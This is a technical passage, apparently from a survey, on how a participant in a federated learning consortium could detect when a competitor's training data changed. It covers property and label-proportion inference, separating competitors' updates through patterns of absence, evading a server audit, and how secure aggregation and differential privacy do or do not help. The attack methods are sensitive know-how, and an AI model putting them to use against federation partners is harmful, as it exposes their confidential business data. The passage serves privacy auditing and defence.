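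A participant can infer properties of others' data that are unrelated to what the shared model predicts. In another test, Melis and colleagues could tell perfectly whether a batch showed people in sunglasses, although the model was learning to predict gender, which was almost uncorrelated with wearing sunglasses. Their plots of the representations showed that the early layers had grouped pictures by such incidental properties. A manufacturer's model might similarly learn to distinguish materials or machine types, even if it is trained only to predict defects.

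In these tests the attacker could isolate the gradient of a single batch of 32 pictures, a much clearer signal than A receives. But Melis and colleagues also tried FedAvg, with three and five participants. Pictures of a particular person made up 80% of one participant's data. For two faces, the classifier scored much higher in eight trials with the pictures than in eight control trials without them, but for two other faces it failed. They suggest that such an attack can't work if the model doesn't represent the property separately from others, which the attacker can't easily know beforehand.

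Their last timing experiment is the closest to A's problem. Two participants trained for 250 rounds of FedAvg, and then a third joined with pictures of one person. The attacker's score for that person rose from around 0 to almost 1 right after the third participant joined. They call this score an AUC, but they probably plotted the classifier's estimated probability, since an AUC of 0.5 means guessing and one near 0 would mean that the classifier was almost always wrong. They describe no control in which someone joined without these pictures, so part of the jump may come from the change in membership rather than from the pictures.

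### Estimating how common each label is

Manufacturer A would like to know whether B's defect rate has risen or fallen. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2019) studied a similar problem from A's position in *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning*. Their attacker is a participant who sees only the global model and removes its own contribution from it after rounds in which it took part.

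The method uses the weights that lead into the output for each label. Training on examples of a label greatly raises the weights leading into that label's output and slightly lowers those leading into the other outputs. In the MNIST example, the average changes were about +3.00 and −0.25. The attacker measures both effects by training copies of the current global model on its own examples, one label at a time.

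It then works out how many participants hold a given label. Suppose $M$ participants take part in a round, each holds $L$ labels on average, and $x$ of them hold the label in question. If $u$ is the rise from that label, $v$ the (negative) change from any other label, and $G$ the change in the global model, then

$$x\,u + (ML - x)\,v = M\,G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{M\,(G - L\,v)}{u - v}.$$

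With ten participants, four labels each and a change of 0.30 in the global model, the number of participants who hold the label is $x$ = 10 × (0.30 + 1.00) / 3.25 = 4.

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. Each participant had three to five main labels and a few examples of others. The attacker correctly decided whether a label was present in 92% to 99% of rounds, but nearly every label must have been present nearly every time. If each participant has four of ten labels at random, the chance that none of the ten participants in a round has a given label is only 0.6%, so someone who always answered "present" would be right more than 99% of the time.

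The results for counting participants are more convincing. The attacker's estimate was within one of the true number in 91% to 100% of rounds. By the same reasoning, always guessing four would come that close about 67% of the time on the ten-label datasets.

The researchers also tried to group labels by how common they were over the whole of training. Some labels had a full set of examples, others a quarter and others a fifth. The attacker found exactly the right groups in 90% to 100% of runs. The researchers had chosen these amounts after seeing a clear difference between labels only at a fourfold gap, though a quarter and a fifth are much closer than that. The method isn't designed to show when a change happened, because it reflects the training so far rather than the latest round.

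A can apply the same idea to B's share of defects, since counting participants doesn't help when B is the only other one. A already has defective and sound components to train on, but it also needs a good estimate of how much data B uses per round, because 200 defective parts are 4% of a batch of 5,000 but 2% of a batch of 10,000.

*Whispers of Data* (2025) uses changes over time more directly. Its attacker simulates participants with known mixtures of labels and records how well their models perform on each label as training proceeds. The attacker then trains another model to estimate, from such a record, the share of each label in a target participant's data. In a two-party federation, A could try this on B's extracted models, but in a larger one A would have only the average of the others' models.

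### Dating attacks on a computer network

The time of an event can be secret in other fields too. In *FL-TIA*, Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues studied organisations that jointly train a model to recognise attacks on their computer networks. An outsider who can tell when one organisation's training data contain more attacks may learn when that organisation is busy defending itself.

The event detector needs the organisation's own model from two different times. Its assumed user is an eavesdropper who captures both models on their way to the server. The detector runs the same artificial data through both models and compares the outputs by cosine similarity. To find out whether attacks became more or less common, it also trains reference models on mixtures with known shares of attack data and checks which reference model each captured model resembles most.

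In one example, the share of attack data rose from 20% to 80%, and the detector correctly identified the change as an increase. In a wider test, it estimated shares ranging from 1% to 99%. The typical error, calculated from the reported mean squared errors, was about 8 percentage points for models trained on 1,000 records and 17 points for those trained on 10,000. Errors of that size would obscure a rise in B's defect rate from 2% to 4%.

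In a two-party federation, one participant could extract the other's models and run the same comparison on them without intercepting anything. Sandeepa and colleagues didn't test the detector on an average of several participants' models.

Their other attack estimates when a particular record entered the training. The attacker is a participant who breaks the protocol by feeding artificial records into the training to help build the attack's classifier. Averaged over absent and present records, the attack was right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is for artificial records that the experimenters had added themselves.

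The attacker's classifier kept its accuracy when it was retrained in every round, but lost accuracy over the next ten rounds when it was trained only once. This finding is still useful to an auditor. A would have the same problem, because it would be looking for the effect of a shift in a model that keeps changing.

### When one record entered or left

More recent work uses a long series of models to work out when the training data changed. In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) try to find every period in which a given record was part of the training data. Their attacker takes no part in the training and can't see the model's weights. The attacker must already have the record, and gets a prediction on it from each successive version of the model.

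The attacker learns what an entry or exit looks like by training its own series of models while adding and removing known records. It then trains a neural network to label each point in a series of predictions as an entry, an exit or neither. In the main tests, the target models went through 60 or 80 updates.

Fu and colleagues score the result with F1, which combines the share of versions named by the attacker that contained the record and the share of all versions containing the record that the attacker found. A perfect score is 100%.

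| Models | Score for single versions | Score for whole periods |
|---|---|---|
| Three small language models | 84–91% | 69–84% |
| Three image classifiers | 71–80% | 64–71% |

An attack that tested each version separately scored 57% to 82% for single versions, mostly because it almost always classified the record as present. An attack that compared neighbouring versions, as A does, scored 39% to 67%.

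In one case where the methods failed, a record left the training data at update 36 and returned at update 70. After it left, the model's confidence on it kept fluctuating, sometimes by as much as when the record entered or left. The comparison of neighbouring versions put the return at update 40. CUSUM put the departure at update 45, even though Fu and colleagues had given it the number and order of the changes.

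This is a warning about A's method, but the two problems differ because a single record barely affects a model, while a distribution shift can involve hundreds or thousands of records at once. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, it was easier to tell when larger updates had happened. Still, the comparison suggests that A would do better to simulate a federation and learn the shape of a shift over several rounds than to rely on the largest jump between two rounds.

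The attacker also needs most of the model versions. On one language model, the score for single versions fell from 90% when the attacker had every version to 73% with half of them and 48% with a quarter. A participant in a cross-silo federation normally receives every model, so it's better placed to run this attack than most outside customers. But A can't use the attack without B's records, which it doesn't have.

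Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, explain part of the advantage of having the whole series of models. They study an auditor who inserts a test record at a chosen step and then tries to detect it. They prove that the series gives a more powerful test than the final model alone when the model is an average of the data. For example, if the average of ten numbers is 5.0 and adding an eleventh raises it to 5.5, the new number must be 11 × 5.5 − 10 × 5.0 = 10.5. Someone who sees only the 5.5 can't work this out. Their attacks on neural networks also did better with the series.

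### When a participant deletes data

Federated unlearning removes the influence of some data from a shared model without retraining it from scratch, for example after a patient withdraws consent. This is another change in one participant's data, and several recent attacks compare the models before and after it.

*Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the server infers which labels the deleted records had, using the global model and the affected participant's own model from before and after the deletion. In experiments with ten participants, the attack always found the right labels when their data were similar and one of them deleted everything, or all of them deleted an entire class. When one participant deleted 1% of its records, the average overlap between the inferred and true labels was 62% to 93%, depending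 on the deletion method, the dataset and the number of labels involved.

A lacks the participant's own models but might not need them. The paper's derivation implies that the change in the global model equals the change in the participant's model multiplied by the participant's share of the data. If so, both changes point in the same direction, and A can find that direction from the change in the global model. This holds only if no other participant's model changes. Some unlearning methods have the remaining participants train again, so the global model's change also includes theirs.

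*Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) also uses the difference between the two global models, but combines it with the affected participant's gradients, isolated during the original training. A has the difference but can isolate those gradients only if there are two participants in total.

In *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning*, Quan and Montana (2026) study an attacker who is one of the participants. In their system, which isn't FedAvg, every participant uses the same fixed network to turn images into features, and the server keeps running totals calculated from these features and the labels. After each change, the server computes a simple classifier from the totals and sends it to everyone.

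With one feature and one output, the classifier is a single number, $W = G/(S+\gamma)$, where $S$ and $G$ are the hidden totals and $\gamma$ is a fixed constant. If participant A receives $W = 0.6$, the server might hold $G = 6$ and $S+\gamma = 10$, or $G = 12$ and $S+\gamma = 20$. By watching passively, A can learn that $W$ has changed, but not what the totals are.

An attacker can tell the two cases apart by submitting a change whose effect it knows. If it adds 1 to $G$, the classifier becomes 7/10 = 0.70 in the first case and 13/20 = 0.65 in the second. By doing this before and after someone deletes data, the attacker can calculate exactly what disappeared. With 512 features and ten labels, it needs at least 52 responses before the deletion and at least 52 after. The calculation requires that nobody else changes anything while the attacker collects each set of responses, and that only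 one deletion happens between the two sets.

Under these conditions, and when the server sent its classifiers at high precision, Quan and Montana recovered the label of every deleted image they tested. But an attacker who submits made-up or duplicate changes breaks the rules, and a server that checks submissions could reject some of them.

### Knowing that something changed and knowing what

The attackers in these studies start from very different positions.

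| Study | What the attacker sees | What else it needs | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunner and Montuoro | Global models, as a participant | Its own records, to compare representations | That labels shifted, if it can tell the shift from noise |
| Melis and colleagues, timing tests | The other participant's gradient for each batch | Examples with and without the property | When the property appears and disappears |
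| Melis and colleagues, new participant | Global models, as a participant | Pictures of the person | When someone with that person's pictures joins |
| Wang and colleagues (2019) | Global models, as a participant | Examples of every label; rough facts about the others' data | How many participants hold a label |
| Sandeepa and colleagues, event detector | One participant's own models | A sample of similar data | Whether attacks became more common |
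| Fu and colleagues | Predictions from successive versions | The record itself; data for practice models | When the record entered and left |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Individual and global models, as the server | Nothing beyond the server's usual information | Labels of deleted records |
| Quan and Montana | Every classifier, as a participant who interferes | Known changes to submit; a quiet period | The totals that a deletion removed |

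Examples of the expected change do more than give it a name. They also make it easier to detect. Suppose a shift moves the others' average by a distance $D$ in a network with $d$ weights, and each weight also varies by random noise of size $\sigma$. An attacker who knows the direction of the shift can measure movement in that direction only, and the shift stands out by $D/\sigma$ standard deviations. An attacker who measures the total squared distance picks up the noise in every weight, and the shift stands out by only

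$$\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}} .$$

The attacker who knows the direction of the shift needs a shift of $3\sigma$ to reach three standard deviations. Without that knowledge, it needs about $16\sigma$ in the small Census network and $68\sigma$ in the network with 1.2 million weights. Real noise isn't independent from weight to weight, and A would know the direction only approximately, so its actual advantage would be smaller. But A still has good reason to simulate the shifts it expects instead of watching for any change.

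A classifier is limited to the explanations its owner has prepared. If participant A trains one to distinguish "more defects" from "no change", it will output one of these even when participant B has only begun to run its machines hotter. A general shift metric could react to the hotter machines, but also to a participant missing a round. A could use the metric to find when something changed and then compare several possible explanations, leaving the cause open if none fits well.

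A already has the examples it needs to detect a change in B's defect rate, because it has defective and sound parts of its own. It could even look only at the bias for the "defective" class. B's training tends to raise this bias when B's defect rate rises above what the model predicts, and to lower it when the rate falls below that. Brunner and Montuoro measured only entire networks and layers, so their results don't show how well this would work. A change in process conditions could also shift this bias.

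Recognising B's new component is much harder, because A would need process data from that component or a very similar one, and a competitor is unlikely to have such data before the launch. A could perhaps infer that B's defects had increased in a certain week, but it would have to learn the reason from other sources.

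## How the number of participants limits what can be recovered

In a federation of two companies, A and B, A can calculate B's exact model, so only the random variation in B's training can hide a change in B's data. When more companies join, A can calculate only the average of the other companies' models, and B's change is a smaller part of it. But the random variation in their training also shrinks, because some of it cancels out in the average.

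### Dilution

Suppose $N$ participants have datasets of equal size, and B's data shift. A watches one number that depends on the uploads, such as a single weight, the bias for the "defective" label, or the movement along a direction A chose in advance. The shift changes this number by $d$ in B's upload. After subtracting its own contribution, A has the average of the other $N-1$ uploads, in which the number changes by $d/(N-1)$.

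The same number also varies randomly from round to round. If its standard deviation is $s$ for each participant, and the participants vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is $s/\sqrt{N-1}$. Measured in standard deviations, the shift stands out by

$$\frac{d/(N-1)}{s/\sqrt{N-1}}=\frac{d}{s\sqrt{N-1}} .$$

If $m$ of the other participants shift in the same way in the same round, their changes add up to $m$ times the change from one participant.

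Adding participants makes a shift in one participant's data harder to detect, but only slowly. A shift that stands out by 12 standard deviations with two participants still stands out by 4 with ten, so a company in a group of ten is not well hidden. The same shift stands out by 3 with 17 participants. With 1,000 it stands out by only 0.4, which is far too little for A to notice in a single round, so a phone among thousands of others is well hidden.

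Real federations break most of the assumptions behind this formula, including the assumption of equal datasets, which are rare. Suppose B has 7,000 examples, three other companies have 1,000 each, and all uploads are equally noisy. B's change gets 70% of the weight in the others' average, and B stands out by $0.97\,d/s$, almost as much as it would in a two-party federation, so the other companies give it little protection. One of the small companies would stand out by only $0.14\,d/s$, as if it belonged to a federation of about 53 equal participants.

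The participants' random variation may also be correlated, since they all start each round from the same global model. Averaging doesn't cancel the shared part, so unless A can predict it, a shift is harder to see than the formula suggests. If the correlation between any two uploads is 0.2, a shift in one of ten participants stands out by $0.21\,d/s$ instead of $0.33\,d/s$.

A may also not know which number to watch, and may instead measure the total squared distance between models, as in the comparison at the end of the previous section. The shift is then diluted faster. Its squared effect shrinks by a factor of $(N-1)^2$ and the squared noise by a factor of $N-1$, so going from two participants to ten reduces the ratio to a ninth rather than a third. The same probably applies to the general shift metrics, because they respond to movement in any direction.

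Several participants' shifts add up fully only if they point the same way. If B's defect rate rises while C's falls by the same amount, the average may hardly change. If $m$ shifts point in unrelated directions, their combined size is about $\sqrt{m}$ times the size of a single shift.

A can make up for some of the dilution by waiting. If B keeps training on the new data and the model has otherwise settled, A can compare the average of several rounds before the suspected change with the average of several rounds after it. If the noise is independent, nine rounds on each side in a federation of ten give the same signal-to-noise ratio as one round on each side with two participants. But A then learns of the change eight rounds later, and the method doesn't work for a metric that spikes only once.

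### The test with up to ten participants

Brunner and Montuoro ran their attack with two, three, five and ten participants. They kept the total amount of data roughly constant, so each participant had less data in a larger federation. For the participants whose data shifted, the share of even-numbered classes rose from about 50% to 70% on the two image datasets. The shift was smaller on Census.

One participant's data shifted in the runs with two, three and five participants, and three participants' data shifted in the run with ten. According to the formula, three shifts among ten participants stand out exactly as much as one among two, since $3/\sqrt{9}=1$. The same is true of the squared distance, since $3^2/9=1$.

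The smaller datasets make detection harder because each pass over them takes fewer training steps. With batches of 32, two passes over 6,700 images take 420 steps, while two passes over 1,300 take 82. In the earlier bowl-shaped example, the ratio of effect to noise at first grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps, so multiplying the formula's result by the square root of the ratio of steps roughly accounts for the difference.

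| Participants | Shifting | Images per participant | Signal over noise, compared with two participants | With the allowance for dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6,700 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4,400 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1 | 2,600 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,300 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 10 (not tested) | 1 | 1,300 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

By this estimate, the hardest case tested had five participants, not ten. The pooled data of everyone except the attacker also suggest this. The share of even classes in those data rose to 70% with two participants, 55% with five and about 57% with ten.

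Brunner and Montuoro report that the shift was "clearly discernible even in the most challenging setting", and that detection works reasonably well for as many participants as an industrial federation is likely to have, but that the attack won't scale to thousands. Their results support detection of one shifting participant among five. They don't show that A could detect one among ten, which is the case a company in a ten-member federation would worry about.

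The weaknesses of their two-party experiment also apply here. They also changed the gradient metric they plotted for handwritten digits, from CMD in the sensitivity test to cosine similarity in this one.

Each participant's dataset shrank as the experiment added participants, which made the attack harder. This wouldn't happen in a real federation, where each company that joins brings its own records. For one shift among ten full-sized datasets, the formula's 0.33 is therefore a better guess than 0.15. A shift that stood out strongly with two participants might still be visible with ten, but that would need to be tested.

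### An upper limit on the leak

*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calculates a limit on what an observer could learn about one participant from the sum of everyone's updates, whatever method the observer uses. The observer is a server that sees only this sum because of secure aggregation, so it is in nearly the same position as A.

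They measure the leak in bits of mutual information, which is how much seeing the sum reduces the observer's uncertainty about one participant's update. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

The main part of the limit is easy to derive for a single number that follows a bell curve. If each participant's number has variance $s^2$, the sum has variance $Ns^2$. Someone who already knew B's number would still be uncertain about the other $N-1$, which together have variance $(N-1)s^2$. The mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio:

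$$\frac12\log_2\frac{N}{N-1}\ \text{bits}.$$

In a large federation this is about $0.72/N$, so doubling the number of participants halves the leak.

An update contains many numbers. If gradients vary in $k$ independent directions and each participant computes its gradient on a batch of $b$ examples, the limit for one round is

$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2\frac{N}{N-1}+\frac{C\,k}{(N-1)\,b} .$$

The second term accounts for gradients that don't follow a bell curve, and the constant $C$ depends on their distribution. The limit over several rounds is the sum of the limits for each round, so it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

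A knows more than this server because it knows its own update. Elkordy and colleagues cover a similar case, in which some participants share their updates with the server. The server can subtract those updates, so $N$ in the formula becomes the number of participants who don't share theirs. A can likewise subtract its own update, which replaces $N$ with $N-1$ and changes the main term to $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{N-1}{N-2}$.

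| Participants | Server sees only the sum (bits per direction and round) | A also knows its own update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | no limit |
| 3 | 0.292 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.161 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.039 |

With two participants, the formula for A's limit divides by zero, so there is no limit. This makes sense because A can calculate B's upload exactly. With ten participants, knowing its own update raises A's limit by only 12%.

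These numbers apply to every direction in every round. If gradients vary in 1,000 independent directions, the main term alone allows A to learn 85 bits per round in a federation of ten. A needs only one bit to know whether B's data have shifted. A may learn far less than this upper limit allows, but the limit is too high to rule out A detecting a shift.

The proof also depends on assumptions that A's federation doesn't meet. It covers only participants who send a single gradient per round, whereas participants in FedAvg take many local steps. Its assumption about gradients excludes networks whose units output zero when their summed input is negative, such as those in the experiments by Brunner and Montuoro.

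More importantly, the proof assumes that all participants' data come from the same distribution, and a shift in B's data violates that assumption. The others' updates hide B's because they vary in the same directions. If the new component of B's data pushes the model in a direction in which the others' updates hardly vary, they can't hide it. Elkordy and colleagues construct an extreme example in which three participants' updates are zero in the same places and an observer can tell with certainty which of two possible updates a fourth participant sent. They argue that this is very unlikely when all participants' data are alike, but that condition no longer holds once B's data have shifted.

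Their experiments do cover FedAvg. They estimated the mutual information with a neural network, and it fell roughly in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of participants, $N$, rose from two to 50. It also fell as participants were added when their data differed from the start, both for photographs with different label mixes and for characters written by different people. So lasting differences between companies' data probably don't cancel the privacy benefit of a larger federation.

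With more than 20 participants, the sum revealed less than 0.1% of the information in one participant's dataset per round. But a participant's 1,200 images of digits contained an estimated total of about 680,000 bits, and 0.1% of that is still 680 bits. The measurement also has little to do with shifts in the data, because it came from repeating each FedAvg round many times with the same data in a different random order. It therefore measured how much the sum revealed about the effects of that order.

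They also found that the leak grew as they raised the number of local passes from one to ten, though by less with each extra pass. This supports the earlier suspicion that more local training doesn't hide B's data.

### Recognising records and properties in larger federations

Other attacks also get weaker as the number of participants grows, but at different rates. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a participant could recognise photographs from the others' training data, and varied the number of participants from two to five.

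If the attacker's scores for training photographs and other photographs follow two bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 89% means the centres of the curves are 2.45 standard deviations apart. Dilution divides this distance by $\sqrt{N-1}$, which gives an expected accuracy for each larger federation.

| Participants | Measured accuracy | Expected from dilution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.0% | starting point |
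| 3 | 78.1% | 81% |
| 4 | 76.7% | 76% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 73% |

The agreement is fairly good up to four participants, but the measured accuracy then drops faster. Single steps are weak evidence, because the 73.1% mentioned earlier was also for four participants, with the same photographs and type of network. The two four-participant results differ by 3.6 points, which is more than the drop from three participants to four.

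The overlap between the participants' training sets, mentioned earlier, probably also made photographs easier to recognise in the larger federations.

Melis and colleagues tested up to 30 participants, who exchanged gradients after every batch. Only the attacker and one other participant had data with a certain property. With 12 participants, the attacker's score for detecting the property in photographs (for example, that someone wore sunglasses) was about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell further with more participants.

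In the experiment on online reviews, the attacker tried to tell whether a particular person had written some of the training texts. For some authors, the score hardly fell even with 30 participants, which Melis and colleagues attribute to unusual combinations of words. This kind of text model stores a separate list of weights for each word, and a training step changes only the lists for words in the batch. If only one participant's texts contain a rare word, the other participants' training adds no noise to that word's weights.

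The same could happen to a manufacturer. Suppose the defect model has a separate input for each raw material, and B is the only participant that starts using titanium. With plain gradient descent, no one else's training changes the weights attached to the titanium input, so $s$ is zero and B's change stands out however many participants there are. If one of these weights changes by 0.1 in B's copy, it changes by about 0.0001 in the average of 1,000 participants, which is still easily visible at standard precision. An auditor should therefore look for inputs that only one participant uses, even in a large federation.

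Ten participants aren't necessarily enough to hide individual records either. *Res-MIA* (2026) describes an attack that recognises training records in a federation of ten participants. The attack scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on the same scale, depending on whose records the attacker was looking for.

These results show that averaging doesn't erase one participant's influence. They don't provide a detection rate for shifts, though, because recognising a record is a different task from working out when a participant's data changed.

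### Whose data changed?

With two participants, any change that A didn't cause must have come from B. With more, A may detect a change without knowing which participants caused it, or even how many did. In a federation of five, for example, a weight in the average of the other four uploads might rise by 0.02 because it rose by 0.08 in one of them or by 0.02 in all four.

Melis and colleagues conclude that an attacker generally needs outside information to identify which participant the data belongs to. For example, if the training photographs show a particular person, the attacker could check which participant knows that person. If the photographs appear just after a new participant joins, they probably belong to that participant.

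A competitor often has such information. It may know from the trade press that only C is about to launch a product. It may also know when the others update their data. If B swaps in new records on the first of each month and C on the 15th, a jump on the 16th points to C. And if one company holds most of the data, a large jump probably came from that company, because a company with little data could hardly have caused it.

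These guesses can be wrong, especially when one company's shift coincides with another's ordinary swap. But A can sometimes separate the others' contributions without knowing anything about their business.

### Using absences to separate the participants

Suppose A is in a federation with three others, and one of the three is absent in each round. After subtracting its own contribution, A multiplies the others' average by the number of others present to get their total. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three participants' values for some weight, in arbitrary units, A might find

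$$a+b=10,\qquad b+c=12,\qquad a+c=8 .$$

Adding the three equations counts each value twice, so halving the result gives $a+b+c=15$. Subtracting each equation from this total gives $c=5$, $a=3$ and $b=7$. A therefore has three individual values, although it received only averages.

Güler and colleagues (2021) show in *Securing Secure Aggregation* how a server can use this pattern of participation to get around secure aggregation. They prove that if the server picks a random, sufficiently large share of the $N$ participants in each round, and the participants' models stay the same, the server can almost certainly calculate every individual model after $N$ rounds.

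If everyone takes part in every round, A gets the same equation, $a+b+c=15$, each time and can't separate the values. But a single absence reveals the absent participant's value. If the total is 10 when C is missing, $c$ must be 5. In a federation of companies that normally all take part, a server outage at B could therefore let A estimate what B contributes.

Two participants who are always present or absent together remain inseparable, however many rounds A observes. A can calculate only their sum.

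### Why the equations are only approximate

The example treats $a$, $b$ and $c$ as fixed, but every participant trains again in each round and uploads different values, so each new round adds several unknowns along with an equation. A can only assume that the contributions stay roughly constant and accept the resulting error.

If each contribution varies independently with standard deviation $s$, the error in $b$ is about $1.2s$ in the example with three equations. When A relies on a single absence, the error is larger, at $\sqrt{2N-3}\,s$, because A subtracts one noisy total from another. This error is $2.2s$ with four participants including A and $4.1s$ with ten, so the absent participant's contribution also gets harder to isolate as the federation grows.

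A shift makes matters worse because it changes a value that A assumes is constant. Suppose the second participant's data shift after the first equation, and $b$ rises from 7 to 8. The second equation becomes $b+c=13$, and A calculates $a=2.5$, $b=7.5$ and $c=5.5$. A finds only half of the change in $b$ and wrongly concludes that the other two values have changed as well.

So and colleagues avoided most of this problem by waiting until the model had almost stopped changing. They trained a digit-recognition model with 40 participants, eight of whom took part in each round. They then reconstructed each participant's model from the global models of 40 late rounds, with an average squared error of 0.17% of its squared length, or a typical error of about 4% of its length.

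Even a reconstruction within 4% of a participant's model may be too inaccurate for A to detect a subtle change in that model. In the earlier example, the list of weights had length 10 and moved by 0.1 in a round, so a 4% error would be 0.4, four times that movement. Late in training, all participants' models are nearly identical, so using the global model as the estimate for every participant might also give a small error.

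Kerkouche and colleagues deal with the variation more directly by assuming that each participant has a typical update and treating departures from it as noise. With more rounds than participants, they can then use ordinary linear regression to find the typical updates that best fit all the observed totals. The known input is which participants took part in each round.

They improve on it by reducing each update to a single number before separating the participants. In each round, they train a simple classifier on similar data they hold to recognise the property they are looking for. The classifier multiplies each entry of an update by a weight and adds up the results, so its score for the sum of the updates equals the sum of the participants' scores. They then separate only one number per participant instead of a full update, which usually reduces error.

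In the main tests, the attacker was a server that observed 50 participants for 300 rounds, with a fifth of them taking part in each round. It tried to identify the five participants who had a particular record, or who were sabotaging the training. The improved method typically needed about 100 rounds, twice the number of participants, to reach a stable result. No method of this kind can work reliably with fewer rounds than participants.

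A larger federation made identification harder because each total included more updates and the attacker had to separate more participants using the same 300 rounds. When the attacker tried to identify saboteurs by reconstructing whole updates, its F1 score fell from 100% with 50 participants to 69% with 100 and 21% with 200. The improved method lost less accuracy.

Kerkouche and colleagues note that a participant who sees the global model in every round could run the same attack. The participant would also need a list of who took part in each round, which the server has automatically but A might not. If the server sends the model only to the participants picked for that round, A misses most rounds and needs a much longer training run.

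Inviting only some of the companies to each round has another disadvantage for an operator, because Elkordy and colleagues' limit depends on how many participants are in the round, not on how many belong to the federation. If 20 companies belong but only five take part, including A, the main term of A's limit rises from 0.039 to 0.208 bits per direction. B's absence from most rounds reduces the total leak about B, but A can learn more about B in each round that B joins.

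None of these attacks identifies when one participant's data changed. To do that, A would have to estimate two typical updates for each of the other participants, one before the suspected change and one after it. In a federation of ten, A would have to estimate 18 unknowns instead of nine, and would need at least nine rounds before the change and nine after it, with sufficiently varied participation in each period. Companies that take part in nearly every round would rarely produce that many different combinations of participants.

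## Protections that work against a participant, and those that do not

Most protections for federated learning guard against the server or an outsider. A protection can stop A from detecting a change at B only if it alters what A receives or what B trains on. Brunner and Montuoro tested no protections, but they ruled out homomorphic encryption as a defence against a participant and thought differential privacy looked relevant. Most tests of protections concern attacks on individual records, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether a protection hides distribution shifts.

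### Encrypting the uploads

With secure aggregation, participants mask or encrypt their uploads so that the server learns only the sum. One way to do this is homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add encrypted models without decrypting them. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) analyses what cross-silo federations need from such schemes. The main threat there is the server, which could otherwise read every participant's upload.

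Encryption doesn't reduce the information available to participant A, because A still receives the average in readable form. Secure aggregation is worth having, since it doesn't make the shared model less accurate, but an operator shouldn't present it as protection between competitors.

Secure aggregation does help if A and the server work together, because otherwise the server could pass B's upload to A. Elkordy and colleagues explain that the two can then learn only the sum of everyone else's uploads, which A can already calculate alone. Secure aggregation would also block the event detector that Sandeepa and colleagues built for an eavesdropper, because the detector needs one participant's own models. They suggest this defence but leave it to future work.

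### Auditing the participants

A server could try to catch the attacker instead. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) tests an audit in which the server sends every participant the same 16 secret examples in each round. Each participant computes the gradient on them and returns a short fingerprint of it. The server compares the fingerprints with its own and measures how long each participant took to answer.

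With five participants, the fingerprints identified all 48 attackers who had altered their copy of the model, with no false alarms. A doesn't alter anything, so its fingerprint would be correct, which leaves timing as the way to detect it. Comparing each participant's timing with its own past never caught a passive attacker, because the attacker did the extra work from the start. Comparing participants with each other caught it under ideal conditions, but wrongly flagged half of the honest participants once simulated network delays varied by 200 milliseconds.

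A can avoid a delay by answering the server first and analysing its saved models overnight, and Kuehne-Schlinkert lists this among the ways to evade the audit. The paper suggests that a cryptographic proof of correct training could close some of the gaps. But the proof wouldn't show that A had done nothing else with the model, such as copying it to another computer. A contract can forbid participants from keeping old models, but the server can't check whether they comply.

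### Noise that hides one record

Differential privacy limits what A can learn from the models it receives, whatever method it uses. A randomised training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one added or removed record, and any set of outcomes $E$,

$$P[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in E]+\delta .$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring $\delta$, one record can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely.

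A distribution shift changes many records at once. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, give the corresponding guarantee for datasets that differ in $k$ records:

$$P[M(D)\in E]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in E]+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

When 100 records change, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 becomes 10, and an outcome can be 22,000 times as likely under one version of the data as under the other. $\delta$ grows about 209,000-fold, so a $\delta$ of 0.00001 rises above 1 and the formula gives no guarantee. If the defect rate at manufacturer B doubles, 120 defective parts replace 120 sound ones. That counts as 240 changes (120 removals and 120 additions), which raises $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 24.

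In DP-SGD, the usual training method, a participant computes a gradient for each record, shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length, and adds noise in proportion to that maximum. The noise is large enough to obscure one record. But if 120 replaced records all push the model in the same direction, they can move it up to 240 times as far as one added record, while the noise stays the same.

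An attack can fail even when the formal privacy guarantee is weak, because the guarantee covers the worst case. Fu and colleagues used DP-SGD with a total $\varepsilon$ of 30, which gives almost no formal protection. Their attack's score for recognising when a record was in the training data still fell from 91% to 36% on a language model and from 78% to 40% on an image classifier. Test accuracy fell by only 3 points for the language model but by 20 for the image classifier.

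Sandeepa and colleagues tested noise against their attack on when a record entered the training, in a federation of 50 participants.

| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy of the shared model | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95.72% | 67.48% |
| 4 | 95.15% | 67.24% |
| 2 | 94.64% | 58.69% |
| 1 | 94.03% | 57.08% |
| 0.5 | 84.75% | 49.96% |

Guessing would succeed half the time. At $\varepsilon=1$, the noise removed more than half of the attacker's advantage and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Removing the rest lowered accuracy by another 9 points. The paper doesn't specify whether its $\varepsilon$ protects a record or a whole participant, and it doesn't test noise against its event detector, which is closer to what A does.

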